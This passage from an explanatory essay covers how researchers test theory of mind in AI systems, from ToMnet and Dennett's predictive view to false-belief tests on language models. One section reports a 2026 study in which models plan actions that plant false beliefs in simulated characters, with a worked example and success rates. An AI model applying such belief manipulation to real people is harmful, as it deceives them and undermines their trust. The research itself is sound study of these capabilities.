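Rabinowitz and colleagues anticipated part of this debate and took their answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People understand each other by using a model of beliefs and desires, which is much simpler than estimating the activity of each other's neurons. On this view, the model is good to the extent that it helps them predict and plan, even if it does not closely match what happens in the other person's brain.

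On this view, whether the system uses a rule about lines of sight or represents beliefs matters less than it seems. If the rule predicts correctly in every situation, including those with screens, messages and two-coloured boxes, it is a good model of the actor's beliefs, even if we call it a rule. If it fails in some situations, the failures show what is missing. Researchers can then test which agents and situations the system's model works for, rather than ask whether it has a theory of mind.

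The reply is strong against Povinelli's objection, which concerns two explanations with the same predictions. It is much weaker against the worry about shortcuts, because a shortcut is a rule that stops working when the situation changes. By Dennett's standard, ToMnet deserves credit for one kind of maze and a few kinds of actor. Its descendant, ToMnet-G, did much worse on types of scene missing from its training. Nobody has used the original ToMnet for planning, the other half of the standard, and Rabinowitz and colleagues say that putting it inside an acting agent is future work.

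Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that many combinations of belief and desire predict the same behaviour. Someone who judges a model only by its predictions therefore cannot say that one combination is right and the others wrong. This may be acceptable for a gridworld actor, since there may be no further fact about whether it wants pink or mistakes pink for blue. It is harder to accept for a person, who can object that she never held the belief attributed to her.

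### Language models and altered stories

Large language models revived the argument because they can take the tests in words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief stories, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman had already shown that such results could be fragile. In one standard story, a person finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she could not. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out, partly in the models' defence, that a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

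In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and Claude. They used Sally-Anne stories, stories involving sarcasm and double bluff, and alterations like Ullman's, which they wrote afresh because the originals might be in the training data. The reasoning models were consistently more robust than older models to changes in the wording and the story. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding solutions that were already within reach, rather than gaining a new way of reasoning about minds. They explain the gains from this kind of training in other fields the same way.

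This explanation may be right, but Ullman's objection was that the models failed when the surface of the story changed. A model that no longer fails has met that objection, whatever caused the improvement. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance, and another, based on role-play, on which even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs.

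### Causing beliefs instead of reporting them

The same survey treats the gap between predicting others and acting on the prediction as a deeper criticism of such tests than memorisation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, addressed it by giving models beliefs to bring about. Suppose the goal is that Liam believes the clock is in the lobby when it is really in the office. The model can move people and objects between rooms, so it could proceed like this:

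1. Put the clock in the lobby.
2. Bring Liam into the lobby, where he sees it.
3. Send Liam out.
4. Move the clock to the office.

Reversing the last two steps would ruin the plan, because Liam would see the clock go. Harder goals combine up to three such beliefs or involve what one person believes about another's belief. The 600 tasks use the same 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception.

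GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 human participants, all of whom had first passed two simple tasks of this kind. Both models and people were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a set of false beliefs were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so on this kind of task it showed little of the gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

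Changing a story's setting, for example from a hospital to a wedding, affected every model's success more than it affected people's, even though the setting makes no difference to who saw what. This is a remaining weakness, because a system that worked only from what each character had seen would not be affected by the setting.

### What a story tells its reader

ToMnet had the great advantage of being given full information, and the reader of a Sally-Anne story has the same advantage. The text states where the marble is, that Anne moved it and that Sally was away. The reader only has to keep Sally's information separate from the rest and never has to infer a fact about the world.

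The story includes the fact that Sally left, whereas ToMnet had to learn from an actor's behaviour how far the actor could see. But the story also leaves more for the reader to supply than ToMnet's maze did, because the reader must already know that people cannot see through walls and can see into a transparent bag. Like Kano's cloth barriers, Ullman's change to the wording therefore leaves the events as they were and changes only who can see them.

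A test that relies on an ordinary transparent material does not meet Povinelli and Vonk's conditions, because the text that models train on contains many descriptions of people looking through windows. A story could avoid this problem by inventing a material, such as a cloth that people can see through only when it is wet, and then mentioning in passing that it has been raining.

The model has the same advantage in Slater and colleagues' tasks. Characters act only when the model directs them, so it knows about everything that happens. The instructions also state the required beliefs, which makes the tasks prompted tests in Gurney's sense.

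A story without the advantage would not mention that the marble was moved. Sally and Tom both see the marble go into the basket. Tom goes out for lunch, while Sally stays in the room. Before he returns, Sally, who wants the marble, walks past the basket and opens the box. Tom will still look in the basket when he comes back, but the reader has to work out from Sally's actions that the marble has moved before they can tell that Tom is wrong.
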